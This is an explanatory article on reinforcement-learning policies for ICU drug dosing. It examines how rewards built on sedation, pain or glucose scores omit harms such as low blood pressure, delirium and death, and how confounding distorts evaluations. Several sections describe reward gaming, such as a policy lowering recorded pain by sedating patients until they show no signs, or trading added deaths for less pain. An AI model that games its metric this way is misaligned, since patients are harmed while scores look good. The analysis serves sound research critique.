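# Harms left out of the reward in learned drug-dosing policies, and constraints that score harm separately

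## What is a learned dosing policy, and what can its reward fail to count?

A dosing policy is a rule that takes what clinicians know about a patient and returns a dose. Hospitals have long used written policies, such as a protocol under which a nurse turns down a sedative when the patient stops answering. In a learned dosing policy, a computer program works out the rule from data. The usual method is reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program adjusts its choices to maximize a numerical score called the reward. Researchers have trained such policies for sedatives, opioids, insulin, heparin, intravenous fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. In *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, Liu, See and colleagues (2020) found 21 intensive care studies from 2010 to 2019, 16 of which dealt with drug doses.

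People write the reward, and it is the only part of training that ranks one outcome above another. If the reward counts only how calm a patient is, a dose that keeps her calm while her blood pressure collapses scores as well as one that keeps her calm and safe.

### Three hours on a propofol infusion

Suppose a 68-year-old woman is on a ventilator in an intensive care unit (ICU) after abdominal surgery, receiving an intravenous infusion of the fast-acting sedative propofol. Her nurses rate her on the Richmond Agitation-Sedation Scale (RASS), which runs from +4 (combative) through 0 (alert and calm) to −5 (unrousable). They want her between −2 and +1, which many trials treat as light sedation. A policy sets the infusion rate every hour and receives a reward of 1 if her next RASS score is in that band and 0 otherwise. The readings below are invented, but the doses fall within the range that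 Liu, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Early sedation using ciprofol for intensive care unit patients requiring mechanical ventilation*, allowed in two real trials.

| Time | RASS | Mean arterial pressure | Propofol rate | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | +2 | 84 mmHg | up to 2.0 mg/kg/h | 1 |
| 9:00 | +1 | 72 mmHg | up to 2.5 mg/kg/h | 1 |
| 10:00 | −1 | 63 mmHg | stays at 2.5 mg/kg/h | 1 |
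| 11:00 | −2 | 57 mmHg | | |

The patient's state is everything about her body that affects what happens next. The action is the infusion rate. The transition is the change from one hour's state to the next, and it is probabilistic because two patients on the same dose can respond differently. The policy, written π, is the rule that maps states to actions.

Training aims at the sum of the rewards over time, which is called the return. Later rewards usually weigh a little less than earlier ones, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

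$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

With γ at 0.99, the three rewards in the table add up to 1 + 0.99 + 0.98, or 2.97. Since nobody can know in advance how a given patient will respond, the quantity that training maximises is the average over all the ways the stay could go, the expected return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G_t]$$

A second policy that cut the infusion at 10:00, kept her at −1 and let her pressure recover to 70 would also earn 2.97, so the two policies are equally good by the only measure in use.

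A discount factor close to 1 can still remove almost all the weight of a delayed harm. At 0.99 per hour, a consequence one day away keeps 79% of its weight, but one 30 days away keeps less than 0.1%. Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026), in *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, used this value to train one policy on pain alone and another on pain and survival. For the second policy, they counted any death within 30 days of discharge as if it occurred in the last hour of the ICU stay, so that the time after discharge did not discount it further.

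### Hidden states and old records

No program has access to the full state. A monitor shows the woman's blood pressure but not how much fluid her vessels hold or how fast her liver clears propofol. Her reading of 63 at 10:00 also means something different from a 63 that has held steady all night. The formal name for this is a partially observable Markov decision process. The standard response is to base the dose on the whole history of readings and doses instead of the latest reading, and Romero-Hernández and Camara used a recurrent neural network to summarize that history.

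Even the readings are less frequent than they appear in an hourly table. *Dexmedetomidine- or Clonidine-Based Sedation Compared With Propofol in Critically Ill Patients* (Walsh, Parker and colleagues, 2025), a large British trial, recommended a RASS sedation score every four hours and a delirium check every twelve. Researchers who build hourly datasets from charts like these carry the last value forward and estimate the rest, so the sedation score a policy receives at 10:00 may date from 7:00.

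Reinforcement learning in its simplest form is trial and error. A program learning the board game Go can lose as many games as it needs to, but nobody can try a hundred propofol rates on a patient to find the bad ones. Some researchers therefore use a simulator, a set of equations for how a body responds to a drug. Training can then explore any dose, however dangerous, and compare two doses on the same virtual patient. But a simulator contains only the effects its makers wrote into it, so if they modelled glucose and left out delirium, no simulated dose will cause delirium.

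The alternative is offline reinforcement learning, which works from stored records of real patients. These patients can suffer harms that nobody thought to model. But the records show only what happened at the doses clinicians chose (their practice is called the behaviour policy), not what other doses would have done. The estimated return is close to a guess for doses that are rare or absent in the data, which are called out of distribution. Training favours the dose with the highest estimated return, so it tends to select doses whose returns are overestimated. Offline methods counter this by penalising departures from clinicians' practice or by lowering the estimates for unfamiliar doses.

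Much of this work draws on the records of one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, through a series of databases called MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care). The current version, *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024), covers 94,458 ICU stays by 65,366 people between 2008 and 2022. It holds infusion rates, vital signs, laboratory results, scores nurses chart at the bedside, and dates of death up to a year after the last discharge. Staff entered all this to treat patients, and Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023) warn in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* that such data are often sporadic and noisy.

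### The measurements

Patients who can communicate rate their own pain, usually from 0 to 10. For those who cannot, nurses use tools such as the Critical Care Pain Observation Tool, which scores behaviour. The bispectral index (BIS) converts brain activity measured at the forehead into a number from 0 to 100, with lower numbers for deeper sedation. *Management of pain and sedation in the intensive care unit* (Boncyk, Rolfsen and colleagues, 2024) notes that readings from such monitors vary between patients, are less reliable in older people and are degraded by movement.

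Mean arterial pressure is the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat, and 65 mmHg is a common threshold for calling it low. Lactate is a substance in the blood that often rises when tissues get too little oxygen. The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) scores each of six organ systems from 0 to 4, with higher scores for worse function. Its 2025 revision, explained in *Using the SOFA 2.0 score* (Lobo, Roepke and colleagues, 2025), counts treatment for delirium as a sign of brain dysfunction. Time in range is the share of time that a quantity spends inside its target interval. It is best known as a measure of blood glucose control, but sedation trials also use it. Liu, Zuo and colleagues counted sedation as successful only if the patient's RASS score was between −2 and +1 for at least 70% of the infusion.

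### What too little and too much sedation do

Patients with too little sedation or pain relief may be frightened, in pain and breathing out of sync with the ventilator. Their stress hormones rise and their bodies use more oxygen. An agitated patient can pull out a breathing tube, and some survivors have chronic pain or symptoms of post-traumatic stress after they go home. Romero-Hernández and Camara cite an estimate that nearly 70% of ICU patients have pain that staff miss or undertreat.

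Doctors once sedated ICU patients deeply, believing they would rest through the illness and remember little of it. According to Boncyk and colleagues, however, several cohort studies found fewer post-traumatic symptoms after light sedation than after deep sedation, and factual memories of the ICU, even unpleasant ones, seem to trouble survivors less than amnesia or delusions do.

The harms of too much sedation appear at very different times, and low blood pressure can come within minutes. Liu, Zuo and colleagues pooled two trials of propofol and a newer relative, ciprofol, and checked patients half an hour after the infusion began. Of 58 patients on propofol, 55 had reached light sedation, and 8 of those 55 had drug-related low blood pressure. A reward for keeping RASS in range would have given all 55 the maximum score. These patients were fairly well, with a median SOFA score of 1, and most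 had just had surgery. The problem looks larger in sicker patients. *Pharmacological profiles and mechanism of action of remimazolam for ICU sedation* describes a pilot study in which clinicians kept 30 patients with a median SOFA score of 7.5 deeply sedated on propofol; 60% developed low blood pressure, under a stricter definition.

Delirium, an acute state of confusion and inattention, takes hours or days to appear. *The impact of sedation depth on the occurrence of delirium and prognosis* (Zheng, Yin and Zhang, 2026) pooled eleven studies with 3,466 patients and found 34% higher odds of delirium under deep sedation than under light. This result comes mainly from the cohort studies, in which sicker patients may have received more sedation. The six randomised trials alone gave an estimate of 25% higher odds, with a confidence interval that included no effect. The evidence on death is firmer,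 with the randomised trials showing 47% higher odds under deep sedation and a confidence interval from 9% to 99%. But two of the six trials compared the sedative dexmedetomidine with other drugs, so depth may not account for the whole difference.

Boncyk and colleagues describe a trial of 336 ventilated patients that provides some of the strongest evidence that less sedation saves lives. In one group, staff paused sedation every day and then tested whether the patient could breathe alone. The other group had the breathing test with usual sedation. Patients with daily pauses spent about three more of the first 28 days breathing without help, and their hazard of death over the following year was 32% lower. A later trial did not reproduce the benefit. The reviewers suggest this may be because its intervention group received more benzodiazepines, an older class of sedative strongly linked to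 delirium.

Other effects appear only when the patient leaves the hospital. *Association of medication-induced deep sedation and emotional distress during mechanical ventilation* (2026) followed 10,204 ventilated patients in 20 ICUs in and around the Bronx, all of whom had lived independently. Those who spent a large share of their first week in deep sedation had an 18% higher risk of dying in hospital or going to a long-term nursing facility than those with no deep sedation. Patients with frequent signs of distress had a 12% lower risk than those with none, but patients have to be fairly awake to show distress, so this is weak evidence that distress itself helps. The study also found that nearly three times as many patients received deep sedation as had an order for it, and that staff sedated more deeply at night. A policy trained on hospital records to imitate clinicians will learn habits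 like these along with their judgement.

Other losses appear even later, and no ICU chart contains them. Rood (2019), in *Prophylactic Haloperidol and Quality of Life*, linked each additional day of sedation-induced coma to a further decline in long-term physical and mental function. Patients also die well after discharge. Of the MIMIC-IV stays that Johnson and colleagues counted in 2023, 11.6% ended in death in hospital and 38.6% were followed by death within a year. Most of those later deaths probably have little to do with sedation, which is partly why they are hard to use as a training signal.

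Switching drugs can replace one harm with another. The American guideline *A Focused Update to the Clinical Practice Guidelines* (Lewis, Balas and Stollings, 2025) suggests dexmedetomidine over propofol where light sedation or less delirium matters most. Later that year, Walsh and colleagues found similar delirium rates on the two drugs in a trial of 1,404 patients. Patients on dexmedetomidine had 54% more agitation and 62% more episodes of severely slow heart rate, and deaths over 180 days were about equal. A reward that counted only delirium would have missed the differences in agitation and heart rate.

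### Omitted harm

An omitted harm is a bad effect of treatment that the reward does not count. A policy can take a measurement as input without its reward counting that measurement. For example, the policy may receive the woman's blood pressure every hour, but if the reward depends on RASS alone, training will use the pressure only to predict future RASS scores.

Some harms are missing from the reward because nobody recorded them. Walsh and colleagues had research staff test their patients' memory and ask about post-traumatic stress six months later, but routine hospital records rarely include these results, so a reward based on those records usually can't count such harms. Other harms are recorded but not scored. Romero-Hernández and Camara's dataset included blood pressure, delirium assessments and deaths after discharge, but their reward scored only pain.

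A dataset can later gain records of a harm it was missing, and designers can then choose to count that harm in the reward. Before June 2022, MIMIC-IV had dates of death for 8,223 ICU patients. That month's release added state death records, which raised the number to 23,844. No reward built on the earlier data could have counted the additional 15,621 deaths.

Some harms are only partly recorded. *Development and internal verification of nomogram for forecasting delirium in the elderly*, a study based on MIMIC-IV, left out some key clinical variables because more than 20% of the data were missing. A blank in a delirium chart may mean that the patient was clear-headed or that nobody checked. If a programmer codes blanks as "no delirium", later audits will miss the cases that nobody checked for. Only new measurement can fill such a gap. For a harm that is already in the records, designers can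 rewrite the reward to include it, or they can score it separately and set a limit on that score.

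## What happened when a sedation policy was trained on pain alone?

Romero-Hernández and Camara trained two dosing policies on the same records by the same method, changing only how much a death counted in the reward. Policy A's reward counted only pain, while policy B's also penalized death heavily. The researchers then compared each policy's doses with those clinicians had given a separate set of test patients. Patients were somewhat more likely to die if their treatment resembled policy A's, and less likely if it resembled policy B's.

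Neither policy ever treated anyone, so this result does not show that a policy trained on pain alone would increase deaths. The paper's first version, posted on 30 January 2026 under a slightly different title, came close to claiming that it would. Its abstract stated that policy A's actions were positively correlated with mortality. The current abstract more accurately describes the correlation as one between mortality and clinicians' agreement with policy A.

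### Training the two policies

The study used 47,144 ICU stays from MIMIC-IV, about seven times as many as any earlier study of learned sedation. Each stay is a series of hourly observations. Every hour, the policy sets doses of opioids, propofol, benzodiazepines and dexmedetomidine, and each dose can take any value rather than one of a few fixed levels. To compare different opioids, the researchers converted their doses to oral morphine equivalents, the amount of morphine by mouth that would have about the same effect.

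The recurrent network, called the encoder, summarises each patient's history as a short list of numbers, which serves as the patient's state. Two more networks, the critics, estimate the return from giving a set of doses in that state. Methods of this kind usually train two critics and use the lower estimate, because training tends to select doses whose return is overestimated. The last network, the actor, is the policy. Training moves its doses towards those with high estimated returns and also towards the doses clinicians gave.

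The pull towards clinicians' doses had the stronger effect. Both policies imitated clinicians closely in typical cases and diverged mainly in patients with many other illnesses, who were less common in the data. The differences between A and B therefore arise mainly where data are scarcest and the critics' estimates are least reliable.

Both policies use the same encoder, which the researchers trained to predict death. Policy A therefore received information about each patient's risk of dying, although its reward gave no credit for keeping patients alive. Sharing the encoder makes the comparison cleaner, because A and B received the same information and differed only in their rewards. It also makes policy A an imperfect example of what a designer who never thought about death would build, because that designer would not have trained an encoder to predict it.

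### The reward

The reward in hour *t* has a pain term and a death term:

$$r_t = -\,w_{\text{pain}}\,\frac{p_t}{T}\;-\;w_{\text{death}}\,d_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the patient's pain in that hour and $T$ is the length of the stay in hours. The death term $d_t$ is 1 in the last hour of the stay if the patient died in the ICU or within 30 days of discharge, and 0 otherwise. Neither term can add to the reward, so the best possible total is zero, for a patient who has no pain and survives.

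Dividing by $T$ keeps long stays from dominating. Without it, a patient with mild pain for three weeks would lower the total more than one with severe pain for two days. With it, the pain terms for a whole stay add up to the patient's average pain (ignoring the discount factor), and the return is roughly

$$-\,w_{\text{pain}} \times \text{average pain}\;-\;w_{\text{death}} \times (1 \text{ if the patient died})$$

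Policy A has a death weight of zero. Policy B has a death weight ten times its pain weight, so a death counts as much as ten extra units of average pain.

Discounting reduces that ratio early in a long stay. At 0.99 per hour, when the policy chooses its first dose, a death at the end of a ten-day stay keeps only 9% of its weight, while steady pain over the same ten days keeps 38%. A death therefore counts 2.4 times as much as a unit of average pain at that point, and the ratio returns to ten only in the final hour. Policy B has the weakest incentive to prevent a death when it is furthest away and there is the most time to prevent it.

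### The agreement score

Each hour, the policy recommends four doses based on the patient's history. The score measures how closely these match the recorded doses over the patient's stay. The researchers calculated it for each drug group and for all four together. A high score means that clinicians happened to treat the patient much as the policy would have.

Romero-Hernández and Camara then tested whether agreement was correlated with death and with the total pain recorded during the stay. They used Spearman's rank correlation (ρ), which runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when two rankings are unrelated. They also recalculated each correlation on 1,000 random resamples of the patients to show how much it might vary by chance.

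| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Death weight | 0 | 10 times the pain weight |
| Agreement and death | ρ = 0.119 | ρ = −0.316 |
| Agreement and recorded pain | negative | more strongly negative |
| Doses for patients with more comorbidities | heavier on opioids | lighter on opioids, with steadier propofol |

Both correlations with death have p-values below 0.0001, but in a sample this large even a weak association will produce p-values that low. The size of the correlations is harder to judge because a patient either dies or survives, so the correlation could not reach 1 even if agreement predicted every death perfectly. If 15% of patients died, for example, the highest possible value would be about 0.62. By that standard, policy B's correlation is moderate and policy A's is weak. The researchers call the effects modest and the findings preliminary.

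Agreement with either policy was associated with less recorded pain, but the association was stronger for policy B, which was also trained to avoid deaths. This is odd, because a policy trained only to reduce pain should do that at least as well. The death term may have happened to make training work better. Agreement may also reflect which patients a policy doses as clinicians do, more than how good its doses are.

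The researchers used the Elixhauser Comorbidity Index, which scores the illnesses a patient had before admission, to find where the policies diverged. Policy A tended to reinforce the dosing patterns typical of patients with more comorbidities, and it relied more heavily on opioids as the index rose. Policy B departed from those patterns by holding opioid doses down and relying mainly on more continuous propofol. In one patient with an index of 21, policy B's opioid doses were well below both policy A's and the clinicians'.

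When the researchers calculated agreement separately for each drug, agreement on propofol doses also accounted for most of policy B's association with survival. Agreement with policy A's propofol doses was associated with higher mortality. The researchers note that earlier studies also favored combining an opioid with propofol, but the benefits they cite from those studies are shorter stays and better ventilation outcomes, not fewer deaths.

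### Does agreement measure good dosing or healthier patients?

Clinicians choose doses based on how sick a patient is, and sicker patients are more likely to die. Statisticians call this confounding by indication. It can produce correlations like these even if the doses make no difference to survival.

Suppose, for example, that morphine has no effect on survival. Clinicians give 2 mg an hour to 100 patients with few other illnesses, of whom 5 die, and 6 mg an hour to 100 patients with many, of whom 30 die. One policy recommends 6 mg for everybody and another recommends 2 mg. Agreement with the 6 mg policy has a correlation of 0.33 with death, because clinicians gave that dose only to the sicker group. They gave 2 mg only to the healthier group, so agreement with the 2 mg policy has a correlation of −0.33, about the size of policy B's. Switching every patient from the 6 mg policy to the 2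 mg policy would save no lives, even though the correlations make the 2 mg policy look far safer.

The real policies are much more sophisticated than this, but they differ in the same direction. Policy A followed the dosing typical of patients with many comorbidities, and policy B moved away from it. Agreement would then tend to be high with A and low with B among the patients most likely to die.

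In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) trained a policy for fluids and blood pressure drugs on the records of 19,275 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. They plotted mortality against the gap between the policy's dose and the clinicians' dose. Mortality was lowest where the gap was zero, which seemed to show that the policy was right. But they found the same pattern for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anybody, and for the blood pressure drugs the three plots were indistinguishable.

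Part of the explanation was that Gottesman and colleagues had sorted doses into a few levels, most of them so close to zero that the policies' recommendations barely differed on the plot. Policies A and B avoid that problem because they choose from a continuous range. The other part of the explanation, which still applies to them, is that sicker patients get higher doses and die more often, so agreement with any policy that recommends low doses will be associated with survival.

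This problem especially affects opioids, because clinicians also use them to comfort people who are already dying. The review *End-of-Life and Palliative Care in a Critical Care Setting* reports that opioids are the most common drugs in end-of-life care and that 60% of ICU patients near death receive morphine. Most of the studies it covers found no link between the doses and how soon patients died. Any end-of-life stays in the training data would show heavy opioid doses followed by death, although the decision to stop trying to cure the patient came before both. A policy that gives a lot of opioids to complex patients will match these records well.

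The confounding probably works in the opposite direction for propofol. The drug lowers blood pressure, so clinicians have reason to avoid it in patients whose pressure is already failing. Patients on a steady propofol infusion would then be more stable on average. This could explain why agreement on propofol was associated with survival for policy B, but not why it was associated with death for policy A. That difference would depend on which patients each policy gave propofol to.

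The comorbidity index is not enough to answer this question, because it describes illnesses from before admission. Two patients with the same score can arrive in very different condition, one after a planned operation and the other in septic shock.

Studies of light and deep sedation give some idea of how misleading hospital records can be. In the meta-analysis by Zheng and colleagues, the odds of death under deep sedation were 2.5 times those under light sedation in three cohort studies, a much larger difference than in the randomised trials. Ceric, Holgersson and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of level of sedation on outcomes in critically ill adult patients*, pooled a larger set of 15 trials with 4,352 patients and found almost no difference, with 33.9% of patients dying in the lighter groups and 34.3% in the deeper groups. They could rule out a reduction in deaths of 16% or more from lighter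 sedation. They attribute the stronger associations in observational studies partly to incomplete adjustment for illness.

Thirteen of those 15 trials had a high risk of bias, mostly because staff knew which group a patient was in. This evidence also doesn't compare opioids with propofol directly. But if a large change in sedation depth has little or no effect on mortality, it would be surprising if a modest change in the mix of drugs had a large effect.

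### Checks that would help

Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested for some of this in *DeepEN*, where they trained a policy for tube feeding on 11,378 patients from MIMIC-IV. They also found that patients did worse the further their treatment was from the policy's recommendations. The association remained after they adjusted for age, sex, weight and SOFA score. They found no association when they ran the same analysis on a policy that chose at random.

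The random policy is the more informative of the two checks. Distance from a random policy predicted death in the unadjusted sepsis plots but not in the feeding study, which suggests that the adjustment removed at least some of the distortion. Tan and colleagues still say that their data cannot establish cause. A SOFA score, for example, does not show that a family has decided to stop treatment, or that a doctor at the bedside thinks a patient looks worse than her numbers suggest.

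Romero-Hernández and Camara report neither check. Their correlations do not adjust for severity, and the 1,000 resamples do not correct for this, because resampling measures chance variation and confounding is present in every resample. Comparing A with B partly substitutes for a control, because anything that distorted both correlations equally could not explain why one is positive and the other negative. But confounding affects the correlations differently if A and B respond to sick patients in opposite ways, as the researchers found.

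A better version of the study could compare patients with similar SOFA scores, exclude those receiving only comfort care, and add two baseline policies, one that always gives low opioid doses and one that chooses at random. If the low-dose policy also had a correlation close to −0.3, there would be little reason to attribute policy B's result to what it had learned about survival.

### Did the patients have less pain?

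The pain scores have a similar problem. The reward counts recorded pain, which for a patient who cannot speak depends on signs such as a grimace or a tensed arm. Sedation suppresses these signs, so a policy could improve its reward by sedating patients until they no longer show pain, whether or not they still feel it. Romero-Hernández and Camara do not test this hypothesis.

Some evidence supports its first step. In *Pain Assessment with the BPS and CCPOT Behavioral Pain Scales* (Wojnar-Gruszka, Sega and colleagues, 2022), trained observers rated 81 ventilated patients in a Kraków ICU before, during and after procedures such as turning them in bed or suctioning their airways. The researchers analysed 1,005 measurements. During procedures, each one-point drop on the RASS sedation scale was associated with a drop of 0.363 points on the Critical Care Pain Observation Tool. Moving from the lightest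 to the deepest sedation in the study, a difference of four RASS points, would lower the pain score by about 1.5 points. The researchers counted a score of 3 as pain, so a drop of that size could cause a painful procedure to be recorded as painless.

It might also reflect real relief, since the deeply sedated patients were receiving painkillers too. The researchers found no differences linked to particular drugs, and behaviour alone cannot show which explanation is right. Signs of pain during procedures were fainter under sedation, but even some very deeply sedated patients showed them, so the researchers concluded that the scales remain useful in such patients.

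If the hypothesis is correct, it may apply more to policy B than to policy A. Propofol sedates but does not relieve pain, and policy B used it more continuously while giving complex patients less opioid. That would help to explain why policy B, with its extra goal, had the stronger association with low pain. But policy A's reward also favored lowering pain scores through sedation, and policy A seems to have used opioids instead. A simple test would be to compare pain scores among patients at the same RASS level. If policy B's advantage disappeared, the pain result would reflect sedation more than comfort.

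### What removing the death weight changed

Some of the study's findings hold whether or not the doses caused the deaths. Both policies were trained with the same data, encoder and method. When the reward left out death, training produced a policy that gave more opioids to patients with many comorbidities, and its doses resembled those given to patients who later died. Adding death to the reward moved the doses away from that pattern. The study gives no support for assuming that a policy good at relieving pain will also be good at keeping patients alive, even though policy A had information about who was likely to die.

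Some of the gap between A and B may also come from unstable training rather than the death weight. When Gottesman and colleagues retrained their sepsis policy several times, changing only the random starting point of one step, the new versions agreed with the original on just 26% of treatment choices. Their method was much cruder than this one, and the pull towards clinicians' doses should make repeated runs more alike. But that pull is least effective in rare, complex cases, which are where A and B differ.

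The study does not show that policy A would have increased mortality if clinicians had followed it, or that policy B would have reduced it. Policy B's reward favours doses that come before survival in the records, whether those doses keep patients alive or are just what clinicians give to patients who would have lived anyway. In either case, agreement with policy B's doses will predict survival in new patients from the same hospital, so its training would produce a correlation close to the one observed.

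*medR* (2026), a paper on designing clinical rewards, calls the second possibility "superstitious learning". A robust patient can survive poor care and a very sick one can die despite excellent care, so the outcome is a noisy guide to which treatments worked. In a severe case of this error, the sepsis policy of Gottesman and colleagues tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died, so the program rated minimal treatment higher even though clinicians had almost never tried it. Policy B's lower opioid doses for complex patients could be good medicine or a milder case of the same error, and the correlations look the same in both cases.

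Even if policy B has learned something real about survival, its reward sets no limit on deaths. The death term is a penalty with a fixed weight, so a policy can offset it by reducing pain enough. Ignoring discounting, a rise of 10 percentage points in the risk of death cancels out a drop of one unit in average pain. A policy that lowered average pain by two units and raised the risk of death by 15 points would therefore score higher. Nothing in the paper suggests that policy B found such a trade, but it would have been rewarded for one. With a larger weight, offsetting the same rise in risk would take a larger drop in pain, but the trade would still be possible, and designers would still learn only after training what death rate they had accepted.

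Policy B's reward also leaves out every harm except pain and death. The policy moved complex patients away from opioids and towards propofol, and its reward does not penalize an episode of low blood pressure that the patient survives.

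## What have dosing rewards counted, and should death be among them?

Policy B's reward counted pain and death. Most other dosing rewards leave death out and count one or two measurements that respond to the drug within hours. Some also penalize harms that appear about as quickly.

### Early rewards

Dosing rewards have counted harms alongside the target since at least 2015, when Padmanabhan and colleagues trained a policy to give propofol to simulated ICU patients. According to *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing* (Yu, Liu and Zhao, 2019), the policy was meant to reach the right depth of anesthesia while keeping mean arterial pressure within range. In 2017, Prasad and colleagues used hospital records to learn when to take patients off a ventilator and how much sedative to give in the meantime. They wanted to keep vital signs stable and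 avoid having to reinsert the breathing tube.

Yu, Liu and Zhao used inverse reinforcement learning to avoid writing a reward by hand. The method works out what reward would make clinicians' past choices look best, so nobody has to list the harms in advance. But it usually assumes that clinicians chose well. If staff sedate more deeply at night, it may infer that deep sedation at night is a goal.

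### What recent rewards count

Later researchers mostly wrote out their rewards. *Patient-Specific Sedation Management via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Eghbali, Alhanai and Ghassemi, 2021) describes a policy for dosing propofol and the opioid fentanyl. In *Reinforcement Learning Approach to Sedation and Delirium Management* (2023), the same researchers added the benzodiazepine midazolam and a score for delirium. *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium* (Lee, Chung and colleagues, 2024) uses a reward that scores delirium alone. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* (Desman, Hong and colleagues, 2025) covers insulin dosing. *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine* (Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues, 2024) covers ventilator settings rather than doses, but it is one of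 the more detailed attempts to combine short-term measurements with death in a reward.

| Study | Treatment | Data | Target scored | Harms scored | Examples of harms omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eghbali and colleagues (2021) | Propofol, fentanyl | 1,757 patients | Sedation score | Blood pressure out of range, high doses | Delirium, death |
| Eghbali and colleagues (2023) | Propofol, midazolam, fentanyl | 1,346 patients | Sedation score | Blood pressure out of range, delirium | Slow heart rate, death |
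| Lee and colleagues | Dexmedetomidine | 2,416 patients | No delirium | Delirium | Slow heart rate, low blood pressure, death |
| Desman and colleagues | Insulin | 6,148 patients | Glucose of 140–180 mg/dL | Low and high glucose, large doses | Low potassium, death |
| Romero-Hernández and Camara, policy B | Opioids and sedatives | 47,144 ICU stays | Low pain | Death | Low blood pressure, delirium |
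| Roggeveen and colleagues | Ventilator pressure and oxygen | 1,118 admissions | Gas exchange | Death, long stays, poor discharge destination | Low blood pressure |

A reward can include a harm and still give it an odd weight. Each reward's formula shows how large a gain in its other terms would offset that harm.

### Three harms at the same price

The 2023 sedation reward has three parts, each worth at most 1 point every four hours:

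$$r_t = r_{\text{RASS}} + r_{\text{MAP}} + r_{\text{delirium}}$$

The delirium part is 1 if the patient has no delirium and 0 otherwise. The other two use smooth curves that are close to 1 inside the target range and close to 0 outside it. For sedation, where the target is a RASS score from −2 to 0, the curve is

$$r_{\text{RASS}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\text{RASS}+2)}} - \frac{1}{1+e^{-10\,\text{RASS}}}$$

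The blood pressure curve has the same form, with a target of 70 to 100 mmHg. Suppose the 68-year-old woman on propofol could end up in any of three conditions:

| Condition | Sedation | Blood pressure | Delirium | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm (RASS −1), pressure 57, no delirium | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Restless (RASS +1), pressure 80, no delirium | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Calm (RASS −1), pressure 80, delirious | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

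The reward gives the same score to a restless patient with good blood pressure and a calm one with a pressure of 57. Few clinicians would consider these equal, since the calm patient is in much more danger. The scores also stop falling soon after a reading leaves its range, so the reward penalizes a pressure of 40 no more than one of 57.

Eghbali and colleagues report that patients in the records were delirious for 73% of their ICU time on average, and they estimate that this would fall to 4% under this policy. No sedation trial has found an effect nearly that large, and the researchers do not explain how they estimated what would have happened at doses the patients never received.

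The 2021 reward can score a partial recovery in blood pressure lower than a decline. The formula calculates a score only if the patient's combined deviation from the sedation and blood pressure targets shrank over the last hour. Otherwise it gives zero, which the researchers intended as a penalty. But the calculated score is often negative. If a patient's pressure rises from 50 to 60 while her sedation stays on target, the published formula gives about −1.5, before any deduction for drug use. If her pressure stays at 50 or falls to 45, it gives 0.

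This may be an error in the printed equation, since the text describes a sedation score close to 1 inside the target range and the formula never gives more than −0.51. (The 2023 version multiplies the exponent by ten, which fixes this.)

Two problems with the 2021 policy would not be obvious from a list of what its reward counts. Its discount factor was 0.001, so a harm one hour later counted a thousandth as much as an immediate one. Every patient in its data survived, so the policy could not have learned anything about death from training even if the reward had included death.

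### An insulin reward with a floor

Desman and colleagues scored each hour by the patient's glucose, $x$, in mg/dL:

| Glucose | Score |
|---|---|
| Below 70 | −1 |
| 70 to 140 | $0.2-1.2\,(140-x)/70$, which climbs steadily from −1 to 0.2 |
| 140 to 180 | 0.2, the maximum |
| 180 to 220 | $0.2-1.2\,(x-180)/40$, which drops steadily from 0.2 to −1 |
| 220 and above | −1 |

They then subtracted $0.001a^2$, where $a$ is the insulin dose in units. This penalty is 0.001 for one unit and 0.1 for ten units, the maximum. Lowering glucose from 190 to 180 adds 0.3 to the reward, so the dose penalty matters mainly when two doses would have similar effects on glucose.

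The score is designed to penalize glucose readings before they become low. A reading of 100, which is normal, scores −0.49, about the same as 203. This discourages the policy from pushing glucose down towards 70, where a small error could be dangerous. The researchers judged the trained policy by time in range between 70 and 180, which counts 100 as a full success.

Below 70 the score stops falling. A glucose of 65 calls for some sugar and 30 can cause a coma, but both score −1, as does any reading of 220 or more. Suppose a man's glucose is 230 after bypass surgery and will stay there without insulin, which scores −1. Suppose also that ten units would have a 10% chance of bringing him to 160 and a 90% chance of dropping him to 40. The expected score for that dose is

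$$0.1(0.2)+0.9(-1)-0.1=-0.98$$

The dose that will probably put the patient in a coma earns a slightly higher reward. In practice, a smaller dose would nearly always be available and would score better than both. Desman and colleagues also used a method that learns the whole distribution of possible returns, to better account for rare events such as low glucose. But every reading below 70 enters that distribution as the same −1, so the method cannot distinguish a mild episode from a life-threatening one.

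The trained policy seems much more careful than this example. It gave less insulin than clinicians when glucose was below 180, and more when it was above 200. Where they disagreed most, glucose averaged 142, and clinicians gave 5.9 units while the policy recommended 1.8. Two senior intensivists, who did not know which regimens came from the policy, rated its risk of causing low glucose as similar to or lower than that of the human regimens. They reviewed only 20 patients, too few to learn much about rare disasters.

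The researchers used a discount factor of 0.67 per hour because glucose changes quickly. At that rate, a consequence one day away keeps less than 0.01% of its weight. They also excluded patients who died in the first 24 hours and used only the first 24 hours of data from everyone else. The training data therefore contained no deaths for a reward to count, as in the 2021 sedation study.

### Preventing delirium, whatever happens to the patient

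Lee and colleagues use a much simpler reward, which is −1 if a patient develops delirium and +1 if the patient reaches the end of the record without it. They warn that dexmedetomidine can slow the heart and lower blood pressure, but the reward counts neither effect. This omission matters because dexmedetomidine caused more episodes of severely slow heart rate than propofol in the trial by Walsh and colleagues.

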